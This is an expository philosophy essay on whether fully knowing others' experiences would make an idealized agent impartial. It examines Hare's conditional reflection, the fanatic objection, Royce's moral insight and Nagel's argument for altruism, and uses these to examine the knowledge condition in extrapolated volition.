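# Whether fully knowing other people's experiences would make an idealized agent impartial

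## The question and the four steps from knowledge to impartiality

Moral philosophers disagree about whether fully knowing other people's experiences would lead someone to give their interests as much weight as his own. R. M. Hare (1919–2002), an Oxford moral philosopher, held that nobody can fully know another person's suffering without forming a matching wish about how he himself should be treated if he were in that person's place. He based an argument for impartial concern on this claim. Others hold that a person could know another's pain in every detail and stay indifferent to it, or enjoy it. Both sides are arguing about an idealized agent, meaning an actual person as he or she would be with fuller knowledge and better reasoning.

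A man is putting up shelves and wants to finish tonight. His neighbour has told him that drilling brings on her migraines. He believes her but has never had a migraine himself, and he picks up the drill anyway. Before he switches it on, he comes to know exactly what her migraine is like: the pain behind one eye, the nausea, how badly she wants the noise to stop. If he still wants to drill, he may have missed something about her, he may have everything right but be reasoning badly, or he may simply care more about the shelves.

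### Knowing that it hurts and knowing what the hurt is like

At first the man has factual knowledge. He knows that drilling causes the migraine, how long it will last, and perhaps which drugs help. He then gains experiential knowledge, which is knowing what a state is like to undergo. The standard illustration of the difference is the philosopher Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who learns every physical fact about colour vision from black-and-white lectures in a black-and-white room. When she walks out and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. C. D. Broad had made a similar point in 1925 with an archangel who has unlimited logical powers and knows all the physical truths about ammonia, but doesn't know what it smells like. Jackson wanted to show that the world is not entirely physical, a conclusion he later gave up, but the example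 of the man with the drill hardly depends on whether that conclusion is true.

The kind of thing Mary gains matters more. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* lists several possibilities. She may learn new truths, or learn old truths under a new representation. She may gain abilities to imagine, recognize and remember red, or become acquainted with red, as one does with a city by visiting it. If the ability view is right, a man who had a migraine last year knows what one is like even while he is thinking only about something else, because he still has the ability. It would be odd to expect that ability to give him a new wish while he isn't using it.

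The claim that knowledge moves people is therefore more plausible for full representation, which means having another's experience or preference in mind accurately and at full strength. Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993), in *Logic, Facts and Representation*, says that Hare's method requires the person deliberating to represent to himself what it is like to be in the other's position. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, points out that the deliberator must also imagine having the other's body, character, beliefs, emotions and desires. A man who is hardly bothered by headaches learns little about his neighbour if he imagines having her headache but keeps his own attitude to it.

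Some philosophers deny that Mary learns anything when she leaves the room. Daniel Dennett argues that we underestimate what she could work out from complete physical knowledge. If someone tried to fool her with a blue banana, she could scan her own brain and detect the trick. If Dennett is right, an agent who knew all the physical facts might also know what the experience is like. On Broad's view, however, an agent could know every fact about the neighbour's nerves and blood vessels without ever having represented her migraine. So anyone who supposes that an idealized agent "knows more" has to specify which kind of knowledge they mean.

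Factual knowledge can also change what a person cares about, but often by affecting a concern he already has. In an example from the essay *On the limits of idealized values*, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but would stop caring in that way if he learned that the puppy was a simple robot with no consciousness, and so had no happiness to care about. The disputed claim about experiential knowledge is stronger, because the man with the drill is supposed to acquire a new preference.

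### Benevolence and impartiality

If he puts the drill down for his neighbour's sake, he is acting from benevolence, which is wanting others to fare well for their own sake. Impartiality is giving equal weight to equally strong interests or preferences, including one's own, no matter whose they are. A person can have either without the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) draws on Bernard Gert's definition, under which an agent is impartial toward a group in a certain respect if his actions in that respect don't depend on which members benefit or are harmed. An agent can meet this definition without wishing anyone well. A killer who picks his victims because they look like a celebrity may be impartial about their occupations and religions. Someone who cared about nobody, including himself, would be impartial toward the whole human race.

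Benevolence without impartiality is far more familiar. The encyclopedia describes a professor who has five children and sits on a hiring committee. She cares for her children equally, prefers them to other people's children, and chooses job candidates by merit. Nobody would call her ignorant of what other children feel, and most people would think worse of her if she cared no more for her own children than for any others.

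The disputed conclusion combines benevolence with impartiality. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought it self-evident that one individual's good matters no more than another's from "the point of view of the Universe", and added that a rational being must aim at the good generally and not only at some part of it. Thomas Nagel accepts the first claim but doubts the second. He argues that people can take up the universal standpoint in thought, but each also has his own life to live, which may give him reasons that the universal standpoint leaves out. Someone could share this doubt while knowing exactly what everyone's life is like.

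Roderick Firth described an ideal observer, an imaginary judge whose reactions are supposed to settle what is right. He gave this observer all the relevant non-moral facts, but also specified that it has no particular interests and no emotions. If he had thought that the facts were enough to make a judge impartial, he would hardly have needed to add that it lacks interests of its own. A being without emotions also might not be able to fully represent a migraine sufferer's distress.

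### The four steps

Getting from the neighbour's migraine to impartial benevolence takes four steps, and people who resist the conclusion get off at different ones.

1. The agent fully represents another's experience. The man has the migraine before his mind as it is for her.
2. The agent acquires a preference, as strong as the other's, about the case in which he is himself in that place. The man now wants there to be no drilling in the case where he is exactly as she is.
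3. The agent acquires a preference about what happens to the actual other person. The man wants her, tonight, not to have a migraine.
4. The agent weighs all such preferences equally with his own. The man's wish to finish the shelves counts for as much as its strength warrants, and so does hers for quiet.

The second step depends on the distinction between hypothetical and conditional preferences. A hypothetical preference is one the man would have if he were in a certain situation. For example, he would want quiet if he were in her place. A conditional preference is one he has now about what should happen if he were in that situation. Rønnow-Rasmussen stresses that a conditional preference is an actual desire, although its object is a hypothetical case. The philosopher Allan Gibbard gave the name "conditional reflection" to the principle that links the two. As Rabinowicz formulates it, insofar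 as I fully know what I would prefer in a hypothetical case, I must now have a preference about that case with the same direction and strength. The principle itself is Hare's, and he accepted Gibbard's reading of him, writing that Gibbard "gets me right" (cited in Daskal 2019, *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*).

A person can accept the first step and reject this one. Rabinowicz gives the example of someone who knows that he would want to cause pain if he had a sadist's character. Knowing this does not make him want pain to be caused in the event that he becomes a sadist, because he regards the sadist's preference as corrupt. This is a good objection to the unqualified principle, but it does not apply to the migraine, since wanting a headache to end is not corrupt.

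There is also a small gap between the first step, which concerns an experience, and the second, which concerns a preference. Some preferences have no corresponding experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* mentions the pharaoh Cheops, who wanted a big funeral after his death. Cheops could not experience his own funeral, so there is nothing to imagine about how it felt to him. For severe pain the gap is narrow, because hardly anyone who undergoes it is neutral about it.

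The third step is different. A torturer can sincerely say, "I would hate this if I were you." He may have represented his victim's pain accurately, and may strongly want nobody to do this to him if he is ever in the victim's position, but he can still carry on because he is not in that position. Likewise, the man can drill all evening without frustrating his preference about the case in which he is the neighbour, since that case does not arise.

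To get from the conditional preference to impartiality, Hare relied on universalizability, the requirement that a moral judgment stay the same when the people in a situation swap roles. That requirement binds only someone who makes moral judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare accepted that anyone can escape the constraints of morality by declining to make such judgments. So even on his account, someone with full knowledge who never asks what they ought to do can have the conditional preference without becoming impartial.

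Somebody who does come to care about the actual other person may still count that person for less than himself. An example of Rabinowicz's shows how little it takes. A professor would like to cycle to the office, with a preference of strength 4. Two students are waiting there and would rather he drove, which is quicker, with strengths of 3 and 2. If he counts all three people alike, the car wins by 5 to 4. Now suppose that he sincerely wants to spare the students the wait, but gives their wishes three quarters of the weight of his own. Their side comes to 3.75, and he cycles. (The sums presuppose that different people's preferences fit on one scale, which Rabinowicz calls highly contentious and grants for the sake of argument.)

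People also reach the later steps without the earlier ones. Many donors to malaria charities don't know what having malaria is like but still want strangers not to get it. So full representation is not necessary for benevolence, and the dispute is about whether it is sufficient.

### Three strengths of the claim

Someone who asserts one of these steps may mean that it follows from the meaning of "know", that rationality requires it, or that people tend to take it. Different evidence would count against each of these claims.

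Hare defended the second step as a truth about meaning. He thought that the word "I" is partly prescriptive, so a person who imagines someone else's situation as his own already sides with that person's wishes. If this is right, the man who claims to know all about the migraine but has no aversion to being in his neighbour's place does not fully know about it, and no experiment could show otherwise. But an opponent can describe an agent who has all the facts and an accurate, vivid image of the pain but lacks the preference, and ask why he should acquire it. Replying that he does not yet "know" settles how to use a word but does not give him the preference. The position is also surprising for Hare, who adopted David Hume's view that accepting a plain statement of fact never includes a desire.

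Rabinowicz suggests that conditional reflection might work better as a requirement of rationality, a condition on "ideally self-integrated and self-confident preferrers". On this version, a person can know what it would be like to be in the neighbour's place and have no matching preference about it, but he is then irrational, like someone who accepts the premises of a valid argument and denies its conclusion. To refute this version, a critic has to give an example of someone who has the knowledge, lacks the preference and still reasons perfectly well. Followers of Hume will think that easy, since Hume held that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than get a scratch on his finger need not be reasoning badly. Still, for the question about idealized agents, this version would serve nearly as well as Hare's, because an idealized agent reasons well by definition.

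The psychological claim is the most modest and the only one that experiments can test directly. A few callous exceptions would not refute it. But the tendency it describes may produce something weaker than an equal preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that imagining what it was like to be Napoleon can be enough to incline a person to ambivalence about the outcome of Waterloo. That is much weaker than wanting Napoleon to win as much as he did. This human tendency might also not persist in an agent whose thinking has been greatly changed by the idealization.

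A person can accept the four steps in different senses. But someone who thinks the second step is true because of what its terms mean, and the third is only a habit of human psychology, should expect impartial benevolence only from creatures with that habit.

### Why the question arises for extrapolated volition

Extrapolated volition is what a person or group would want under idealizing conditions such as knowing more. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should carry out a version of this for humankind as a whole, which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and met several further conditions. He illustrates knowing more with Fred, who asks for box A because he believes that it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so there is a good sense in which Fred wants box B. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition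 (normative moral theory)*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, similarly explains increased knowledge as a better grasp of "declarative facts and expected outcomes". Both explanations concern factual knowledge, and neither includes knowing what it is like to be somebody else. Learning where the diamond is would change which box Fred asks for, but not his desire for the diamond. A selfish Fred could gain more knowledge of this kind and remain selfish, unless one of the other conditions changed him. If knowing more also includes knowing other people's experiences, how altruistic it would make Fred's extrapolated wishes depends on how many of the four steps he would take.

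## Hare's view that knowing a preference means sharing it

On Hare's account, if a selfish Fred came to know other people's lives fully, he would take the second step and acquire matching conditional preferences, whether he wanted to or not. The last two steps require more than knowledge. In *Moral Thinking*, Hare (1981) holds that impartial sympathy requires us both to understand other people fully and to universalize our own preferences.

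Hare's argument combines conditional reflection with two claims about moral language, that moral judgments are prescriptive and that they are universalizable. He had defended both claims since the 1950s. He added conditional reflection later because the two claims alone did not rule out the position of a person he called the fanatic.

### What "ought" commits a person to

Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking. Most of the time people follow simple rules they learned growing up, such as keeping promises. He thought this was usually wise, because someone who works out every case afresh will tend to make exceptions in his own favour. But the rules sometimes conflict, and a person may wonder whether his upbringing gave him the right ones. Settling such questions takes what Hare called critical thinking, which relies only on the facts of the case and the logic of moral words, not on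 moral intuitions. His argument about knowledge belongs to this second level.

A moral judgment, in its main use, tells someone what to do. Hare held that "you ought to visit your mother" entails "visit your mother". He also held that a person sincerely accepts an instruction addressed to himself only if he carries it out when the time comes and he is able to. Since he explained wanting in terms of accepting such instructions, he concluded that a person who sincerely judges that he ought to do something wants to do it, much as a person who sincerely states a fact believes it.

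The obvious objection is that people often don't do what they admit they ought to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare's early reply was that some of these people are psychologically unable to act and others are using "ought" in a weakened sense. Daskal cites Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's remark that Hare is, as far as she knows, alone in holding so strong a view of the link between judgment and action. Daskal rebuilds part of Hare's argument on a weaker sense of prescribing that he thinks everyone can accept.

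Universalizability requires that if I judge that Fred ought to give money to Oxfam, I also judge that I ought to give if I were in exactly his circumstances, with his desires and beliefs. The principle behind the judgment doesn't have to be simple. "Always give true evidence on oath" is narrower than "always tell the truth", but both are universal because neither names anybody. A universal principle about parking could include several pages of detail about the driver's errand and the width of the street, as long as it didn't name the driver.

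### The creditor and the fanatic

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare tried to get moral conclusions from these two features and people's ordinary wishes. In his main example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. If B simply decides to put A in prison, Hare may have no argument to offer him. But suppose B says that he *ought* to. He then accepts a principle that creditors should imprison debtors when they can't get their money any other way, and C is B's creditor. So B has to accept "Let C put me into prison", which he almost certainly doesn't want. Hare thought the argument worked even if B owed nobody anything, because the principle would still cover the case in which B was in A's position.

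The argument depends on what B wants. Most people don't want to go to prison, but somebody might think so badly of debtors that he would accept prison for himself if he ever became one. Hare calls such a person a fanatic. Baron (2023), in *Richard M. Hare*, gives the example of someone who concludes that he too should burn at the stake if he were a heretic, even if it did nobody any good. Baron contrasts him with a supporter of compulsory vaccination who knows that the vaccine will seriously harm a few people and that he could be one of them. The supporter isn't a fanatic, because when he puts himself in each person's position in turn, his wish for the benefits outweighs his wish to avoid the rare harm.

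In *Toleration and Fanaticism*, a chapter of the same book, Hare (1963) presented a liberal's case against a fascist who tramples on other people's interests for an ideal. He conceded that a Nazi with eccentric enough desires might hold moral opinions "against which argument would be impossible" (quoted by Rønnow-Rasmussen). Such a Nazi need not have made any mistake about logic or the facts. Many critics complained that this gave malevolent wishes a legitimate place in moral thinking.

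The fanatic needed to consult only the wishes he already had. He could know that a heretic at the stake wants to get away, and agree that he would want the same in the heretic's place, without acquiring any wish against the burning. Hare lacked a link between knowing about the heretic's wish and having a wish of one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the first full statement of a tighter argument to 1972. But according to Rønnow-Rasmussen, Hare still hadn't formulated the link in a 1976 version, and the philosopher Reed pointed out in 1979 that he needed one.

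### The two propositions

Hare stated the link in *Moral Thinking* by means of two sentences. Without the clauses specifying that the preferences have the same strength, they are:

1. I now prefer that, if I were in that situation, x should happen.
2. If I were in that situation, I would prefer that x should happen.

Sentence 1 expresses a conditional preference and sentence 2 a hypothetical one. Rønnow-Rasmussen illustrates the difference with a man who dislikes opera and learns that a woman badly wants to hear Verdi's *Rigoletto*. He can easily grant sentence 2, since with her tastes he would want to hear it. On Hare's view, once he fully knows this, sentence 1 is also true of him, and he now wants *Rigoletto* to be played in the case where he is exactly like her. He doesn't come to enjoy Verdi, and he may still want silence in his own flat tonight.

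Hare claimed that nobody can know sentence 2, and know what being in that situation would be like, unless sentence 1 is true of him. He called this "a conceptual truth, in the sense of 'know' that moral thinking demands". That qualification limits the claim to someone who fully represents the other person's state. A hospital clerk who reads "severe pain" on a form knows, in an ordinary sense, that the patient wants relief, but Hare's claim doesn't imply that the clerk acquires any wish by reading it.

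### Suffering, the dentist and the word "I"

Hare held this view partly because he thought that suffering includes a motive to end it. On this usage, a patient on morphine who says that he still feels the pain but it no longer bothers him is in pain but not suffering. So anyone who pictures another person's suffering but leaves out that person's wish for it to stop has got it wrong, however vividly he pictures the rest.

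An agent who fully knows another person's experience has to represent the wishes that are part of it. It doesn't follow that he has to have those wishes himself, since a historian can understand Napoleon's ambition without being ambitious. Hare tried to show that the agent must have them by claiming that the word "I" is partly prescriptive.

His example is a visit to the dentist. Suppose a woman hears that the dentist's ten o'clock patient tomorrow will have a painful extraction. She feels a little sorry for the patient. Then she looks in her diary and finds that she is the ten o'clock patient. The extraction will be just as painful, but now she badly wants it not to hurt. In Hare's view, thinking of the patient as herself already involves preferring that the patient not suffer, so this wish isn't a further effect of finding out who the patient is. If she said calmly that she was the patient,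 that it would hurt terribly and that she didn't mind, we would naturally wonder whether she had understood that this was going to happen to her.

Hare granted that "I" also has an ordinary descriptive meaning, which has to do with having a certain brain, memories and personality. He added to this a concern for the person one calls "I", which he thought people have when they identify with someone "either actually or hypothetically". So when the man who dislikes opera supposes that he is the woman who loves it, he already sides with her wish within that supposition.

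The dentist example supports the claim about a person's own future better than the claim about hypothetical cases. The woman really will be in the chair tomorrow, whereas the man will never be the opera lover. Hare was also somewhat imprecise about how strong the shared preference is. In the dentist passage, he wrote that someone who thinks he will be the patient has the same aversion now that he thinks the patient will have. Two pages later, he wrote that calling someone "I" expresses "at least a considerably greater concern" for that person's preferences than for other people's. The argument for impartiality requires the same aversion, because a merely greater concern might give the other person's wish only half its strength.

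Hare also used the claim about "I" to answer the charge that conditional reflection conflicts with his Humean view of facts. He replied that sentence 2 is not purely factual, because it contains the word "I", and accepting it already involves having a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this solution "equally elegant and audacious". Rønnow-Rasmussen objects that it doesn't fit the way Hare had used "prescriptive" in earlier works. In 1952 Hare had called a statement prescriptive if it entails an imperative, either alone or together with factual statements. He could say that "I am the ten o'clock patient" entails "let the ten o'clock patient not suffer", but most people would not expect a remark about an appointment to entail that instruction.

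All of this assumes that a person can coherently suppose himself to be somebody else. C. C. W. Taylor objected in 1965 that nothing would count as a situation in which Smith was Napoleon, so Smith can't imagine one. Hare answered that a proper name brings some of its bearer's properties with it, while "I" brings hardly any. He pointed out that people would understand a sign on a stove reading "I am hot", although a stove isn't a person. "If Jones were in Smith's precise situation" may therefore contradict itself, but Jones can say "if I were in Smith's precise situation" without contradiction. Rønnow-Rasmussen grants Hare this point, though he says he does so reluctantly.

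### Where knowledge of other people comes from

Hare thought that people learn about each other by analogy, from the likeness of other people's situations and bodies to their own, and by listening to what others tell them. They know their own past preferences from memory, and predict their future ones from memory and induction. Hare did not think that people get this knowledge by imagining. "Imagination is a very common source of error", he wrote, because one can imagine experiences that others don't have just as well as those they do. He admitted that he had no answer to a sceptic who doubts that other people have experiences at all, but he thought that nearly every part of philosophy had this problem and that nobody should hold it against his theory in particular.

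For Hare, knowing what it is like to be in another person's position takes the form of correctly imagining being there. Suppose that a motorist moves a cyclist's bicycle and imagines that she will be mildly annoyed, when in fact she is late for a night shift and will panic when she can't find it. He has a vivid image but lacks the knowledge, and any wish he bases on that image will be too weak. Someone who imagines another person's position inaccurately and stays selfish is therefore not a counterexample to Hare's view.

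Since people rarely know each other so well, Hare described a being who would, the archangel, with "superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses". It can take in every feature of a new situation at once, including the consequences of each possible action. The archangel is close to an idealized agent, except that it was never an actual person with limited knowledge. Some commentators read it as a detached observer with no stake in the outcome, but Rønnow-Rasmussen finds no conclusive evidence for this in Hare's text. In his reconstruction, the archangel may start with a preference that opposes the other person's. It then needs some reason to become impartial, unlike Firth's ideal observer, which had no particular interests to begin with.

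### Moving the bicycle

In Hare's example, a motorist wants to park where someone has left a bicycle, and the cyclist is mildly averse to his moving it. The motorist is considering the judgment "I ought to move the bicycle and park my car".

If the motorist accepts that he ought to move the bicycle, he must accept the same judgment about a case in which he and the cyclist swap places. In that case the bicycle is his, he has the cyclist's character and wishes, and another driver wants the space. Because the judgment is prescriptive, he can sincerely accept it for the swapped case only if he now wants the other driver to move his bicycle in that case. But conditional reflection implies that if he fully knows the cyclist's wish, he now mildly wants the other driver to leave the bicycle alone. Hare took a prescription to express a preference, so this wish bears directly on what the motorist can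 prescribe.

The motorist now has a strong preference for moving the bicycle and a mild one against it. A conflict between two people has become, in Hare's word, an "intrapersonal" one, and he proposed to settle it as people settle conflicts among their own wishes. Suppose that the bicycle had belonged to the motorist all along, and that moving it was moderately inconvenient but having nowhere to park was highly inconvenient. He would simply move the bicycle. Hare could see no reason to treat the case with two people differently. (Critics reply that the motorist's two preferences are about different cases and so may not conflict at all.)

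Suppose the motorist's wish to move the bicycle has a strength of 5 and the cyclist's wish to leave it alone has a strength of 2. As Rabinowicz reconstructs the reasoning, the motorist tries extending his preference to the case where he and the cyclist swap positions. His preference outweighs the opposing preference of 2 in that case, so he can prescribe moving the bicycle whichever position he is in. If the cyclist's wish had a strength of 7, the opposing preference would outweigh the motorist's in the swapped case. The preference for leaving the bicycle alone would then carry over to the actual case, and the motorist would have to conclude that he ought to park somewhere else.

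In Hare's version, the motorist gets his parking space. Knowing the cyclist fully makes him give her wish its due weight, but her wish is weak. Hare's argument does not require a motorist to give way to every cyclist regardless of how little she minds.

When an action affects more people, the motorist forms a conditional preference for each of them. Hare thought that weighing these preferences together leads to the same verdict as preference utilitarianism, on which the right action is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences, weighted by strength. He was less definite about which preferences should be weighed. Some people have strong wishes about what their neighbours eat or about their neighbours' sex lives, even if they never find out about either. Someone who fully represented such a person would, by conditional reflection, take on these intolerant wishes too. The Stanford Encyclopedia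 of Philosophy notes that Hare sometimes asked only for impartiality between interests, which would leave these wishes out, and that he listed the question in *Moral Thinking* as "unfinished business".

### Why the fanatic cannot escape in 1981

In 1963 Hare thought that a fanatic could agree that he would hate to be burned as a heretic and still prescribe that heretics should burn. By 1981 he thought that anyone who fully represented the heretic's situation would have an aversion, as strong as the heretic's own, to being burned if he were the heretic. Such a person could go on prescribing that heretics should burn only if his devotion to his ideal outweighed that aversion. Hare now treated an ideal as one more preference, with a universal content, and thought that it should count only according to how many people held it and how strongly. He considered it a kind of egoism to let one's own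 ideal override other people's stronger preferences.

Somebody might really prefer going to prison himself to seeing the law go easy on debtors, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this improbable. If his preference were strong enough to outweigh everyone else's, his ideal would win and the utilitarian would have to agree with him. Hare meant to exclude a fanatic who knows all the facts, reasons correctly and still disagrees with the utilitarian. On Hare's later view, as Rønnow-Rasmussen explains it, when people who are sincerely trying to think critically still disagree, one of them has made a logical mistake or they disagree about the facts.

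Baron doubts that Hare succeeded. He quotes Hare's discussion of a person who would keep all black people in subjection. Hare writes that anyone who has fully represented their situation to himself will have formed a preference not to be treated this way if he is black, and that this preference is inconsistent with the universal principle. Baron replies that such a fanatic can simply disregard the preferences he would have in the other position. He thinks some committed racists may do this.

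The racist could disregard a preference in two ways, and Hare answers each differently. If the racist has formed the conditional preference but leaves it out of the weighing, he is ignoring one of his own wishes, and Hare can call him imprudent, like someone who gives no thought to tomorrow's toothache. If he has never formed the preference, Hare has to say that he doesn't fully know what subjection is like. That answer depends on the principle of conditional reflection, and a reader who rejects the principle will think that Hare still hasn't answered the fanatic of 1963. Hare may not have been entirely sure of his reply. After saying that he thinks his theory can deal with the fanatic, he adds that "at any rate" the argument is usable against "ordinary non-fanatical people".

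### Declining to make moral judgments

Hare did not claim that his argument would work on everyone. The creditor B can put A in prison without ever saying that he ought to, and the argument then has no moral judgment to start from. Philosophers call someone who makes no moral judgments an amoralist.

The motorist could decline to make a moral judgment. Suppose he knows the cyclist's wish perfectly, and it is much stronger than his own. By conditional reflection, he has a wish just as strong as the cyclist's that the bicycle be left alone in the case where their positions are swapped. But he needs one prescription for both cases only if he is making a moral judgment. If he is just deciding what to do, he can want the driver to get his way when he is the driver, and the cyclist to get his way when he is the cyclist. He can then move the bicycle without making a mistake in logic.

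He does give up making moral judgments. He can't say that the cyclist ought not to have left her bicycle there, or that a stranger who scratches his car has done wrong, though he can dislike it. Nor can he say that it is morally all right for him to move the bicycle, since that too would be a moral judgment and would apply equally if he and the cyclist swapped places.

Hare could hardly have claimed that full knowledge of other people is enough to make a person impartial without giving up a view he had held since his first book, that no "is" entails an "ought". If such knowledge were enough, the facts alone would settle what the person should do. A being with all of the archangel's knowledge but no interest in morality could know exactly how badly the cyclist wanted her bicycle left alone and still move it.

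## The view that selfishness rests on failing to see others as equally real

On Hare's account, a motorist who makes no moral judgments and moves the bicycle has made no mistake. Several other philosophers thought he has, whatever words he uses or avoids. Josiah Royce and the young Thomas Nagel thought such a man does not fully accept that the cyclist is as real as he is. Arthur Schopenhauer and some recent writers on personal identity went further and thought he is wrong even to believe that she is somebody else.

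### Royce's moral insight

Nearly everyone believes that other people have minds. In *The Religious Aspect of Philosophy* (1885), Royce complains that a selfish man believes this without fully grasping it. The man thinks of his neighbour's pain as easier to bear than his own. In a passage reprinted in an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, Royce tells him that he has made a ghost of his neighbour, "as the imprudent man makes of his future self a ghost". The man may blush when the neighbour laughs at him and flinch at the neighbour's fists, but Royce attributes these reactions to social instinct.

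Royce argued, as The Philosophers' Magazine explains it, that nobody can have the idea of a desire without sharing it to some extent. So the better a person understands what others want, the more he will want them to get it, other things being equal. But people's desires conflict. If a man drilling holes for shelves has taken in his neighbour's wish for quiet, he wants both the quiet and the shelves. Royce thought that someone who has taken in everyone's desires can only aim to harmonize them, changing some where necessary. He used the term "moral insight" for the recognition that a neighbour's will is as real as one's own.

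Royce's argument depends on his claim about understanding a wish. The claim resembles Hare's conditional reflection without the words "if I were in that situation", so Royce can move directly from representing the neighbour's wish to wanting the actual neighbour to have quiet. It is also vaguer about how strong this want must be. A man who shares her wish to some extent might want quiet a tenth as much as she does, and then he would finish the shelves. Royce relied on the neighbour being as real as the man to get from some concern to equal concern. But two things can be equally real without having an equal claim on someone, just as a stranger's debts are as real as the man's own but he doesn't have to pay them.

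Royce admitted that the insight rarely lasts. He wrote that the illusion of selfishness vanishes for the reader's present thought, but "alas! not for thy future conduct". This explains why people who have had the insight go on being selfish. Forgetting could not explain selfishness in an idealized agent who always kept other people's lives in mind, so Royce's claim is bolder for such an agent than for the rest of us.

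Royce did not think that pity could replace the moral insight, and he called sympathy a "blind emotion". A man upset by his neighbour's groans can get relief by closing the window, and people who are vividly aware of someone's need often feel overwhelmed and try to shut it out. Royce thought that severe bodily pain brutalizes most people, but that remembering it has one moral use, because it allows "a cool abstract estimate" of how bad such pain is for others. The man with the drill could use the memory of a migraine to judge how strongly his neighbour wants the noise to stop, and could then "act with due respect" to her will. The claim that he owes her wish any respect is separate from the judgment of how strong it is, and Royce drew that claim from the moral insight.

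Royce's conclusion also differs considerably from benevolence. He thought the good Samaritan should aim above all to increase harmony and moral insight among people, and only secondarily to make the wounded stranger happy. He defended ridiculing pretentious people and hurting the pride of vain children, and thought we have a duty to increase pain whenever that is the best way to foster moral insight. But most people with a migraine, like the neighbour, want quiet, and someone who had simply come to share other people's desires would be unlikely to arrive at a programme of moral improvement that many of them would hate.

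### Granting that others are real

The main objection to Royce is that an egoist can agree that other people are equally real and remain an egoist. The man with the drill might say, "Her migraine is as real as any I could have. But she is the one who feels it, so why should I do anything about it?" Sidgwick described an egoist of this kind, who claims only that he ought to pursue his own happiness. Royce's diagnosis fits people who imagine that the poor don't feel the cold as they themselves would, and correcting that belief may well change how they act, but Sidgwick's egoist need not hold any such belief.

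Schopenhauer (1788–1860) separated selfishness from the belief that other people are unreal. According to the philosopher David Cartwright, Schopenhauer called the thesis that only one being is real and everything else is mere representation "theoretical egoism". Schopenhauer thought that no proof could refute this thesis, and that anyone who held it needed "not so much a refutation as a cure". He took practical egoism more seriously. A practical egoist looks after himself, and can do so while holding ordinary beliefs about other people.

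Cruel people are a harder case for Royce than selfish ones. Philosophy Now's *Schopenhauer’s Compassionate Morality* lists the three motives to which Schopenhauer traced human action as egoism (the desire for one's own well-being), malice (the desire for another's woe) and compassion (the desire for another's well-being). An egoist can treat other people as if they had no inner lives. But Marshall points out in *Schopenhauer on the Content of Compassion* that a malicious person wants others to suffer inwardly, and so must see them as equally real. A bully who discovered that his victim was a puppet would probably lose interest. On Marshall's reading, the malicious person is better informed than the egoist in this one respect.

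Royce held that anyone who realizes another person's pain as pain stops desiring it. This implies that a bully who wants to hurt someone hasn't realized his victim's pain. But a skilled bully knows which remark will hurt and for how long, often because he has been hurt the same way. If the only evidence that the bully has missed something is that he carries on, Royce has assumed what he needed to show.

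### Nagel's parallel with prudence

Nagel answered the egoist differently in *The possibility of altruism* (1970), where he held that reason requires altruism. According to the chapter *Nagel's Internalism*, he defined pure altruism as the direct influence of one person's interest on another's action, simply because that interest gives the other person a reason to act. Altruism in this sense is not a feeling of sympathy. Nagel later came to doubt that a person must always act from the universal standpoint.

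His model was prudence. Suppose that a woman will be working in Rome in six weeks and will need to speak Italian when she gets there. She has a reason to start learning now, even if she doesn't feel like it. If she claimed to have no reason at all until the plane landed, she would be treating the present as if it were the only real time. Nagel thought that an egoist makes a similar error about persons. Applied to the man with the drill, on a day when he has a migraine himself and somebody upstairs is drilling, the argument goes roughly as follows:

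1. He judges that there is a reason to stop the noise, and in accepting this he already has a motive to want it stopped.
2. He can also think of himself impersonally, as one person among others who are equally real. Whatever he judges about himself, he must be able to judge about that person.
3. Suppose that the only reason to stop the noise is that the pain is his own. When he thinks of himself impersonally, he can still note that this person has a reason to want quiet. But the judgment no longer gives him any motive to want this person to have it.
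4. His judgment about his own pain would then lose its practical force whenever he thought of himself as just one person among others. To avoid this, he has to accept that the pain gives anybody a reason to want the noise stopped. The same goes for his neighbour's pain when he is the one drilling.

Nagel called a reason "subjective" if it is a reason only for the person whose interest is at stake, and "objective" if it is a reason for everyone. Christine Korsgaard puts his conclusion in terms of goodness: if it is good for me to have something, I must regard it as good absolutely that I should have it. Thomas's *The Solipsism of Self-Interest* describes the charge against the egoist, that a person who refuses to be moved by moral considerations implicitly endorses a form of solipsism in which he is the only conscious being in the world. Nagel's point was that the egoist's practical judgments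 make sense only if he is a solipsist, even if he sincerely denies being one.

Knowledge of experiences plays almost no part in this argument. It requires knowing only that another person exists and has a reason to want relief, which a hospital clerk can learn by reading "severe pain" on a form without picturing anything. The argument depends on the claim that a judgment about a reason must keep its motivating force when a person makes it impersonally. That claim is about reasons, and someone could know every detail of everyone's inner life and still reject it.

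An egoist has a good reason to reject the view that selfishness rests on failing to see others as equally real. He can accept the principle that everyone has a reason to relieve their own pain. The principle mentions no particular person, and he can apply it in the same way to his neighbour and to himself as seen from outside. Similarly, a chess player can see that her opponent has an excellent reason to move his bishop and still hope that he won't. She doesn't think that her opponent is unreal or that the rules favour her. Powell concludes in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism* that Nagel's argument fails and that any argument of its kind must fail too. Nagel gave up the view that all reasons are objective.

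He continued to defend it for pain, and his defence is probably the best reply to the egoist. The throbbing and nausea of a migraine seem bad enough to explain why a man wants it to stop, without the further fact that the migraine is his. But his neighbour's migraine has the same throbbing and nausea. If these give him a reason to relieve his own migraine, the egoist has to explain why they don't give him a reason to relieve his neighbour's. Experiential knowledge does help here, since a man who has never had a migraine may not see how bad it is in itself.

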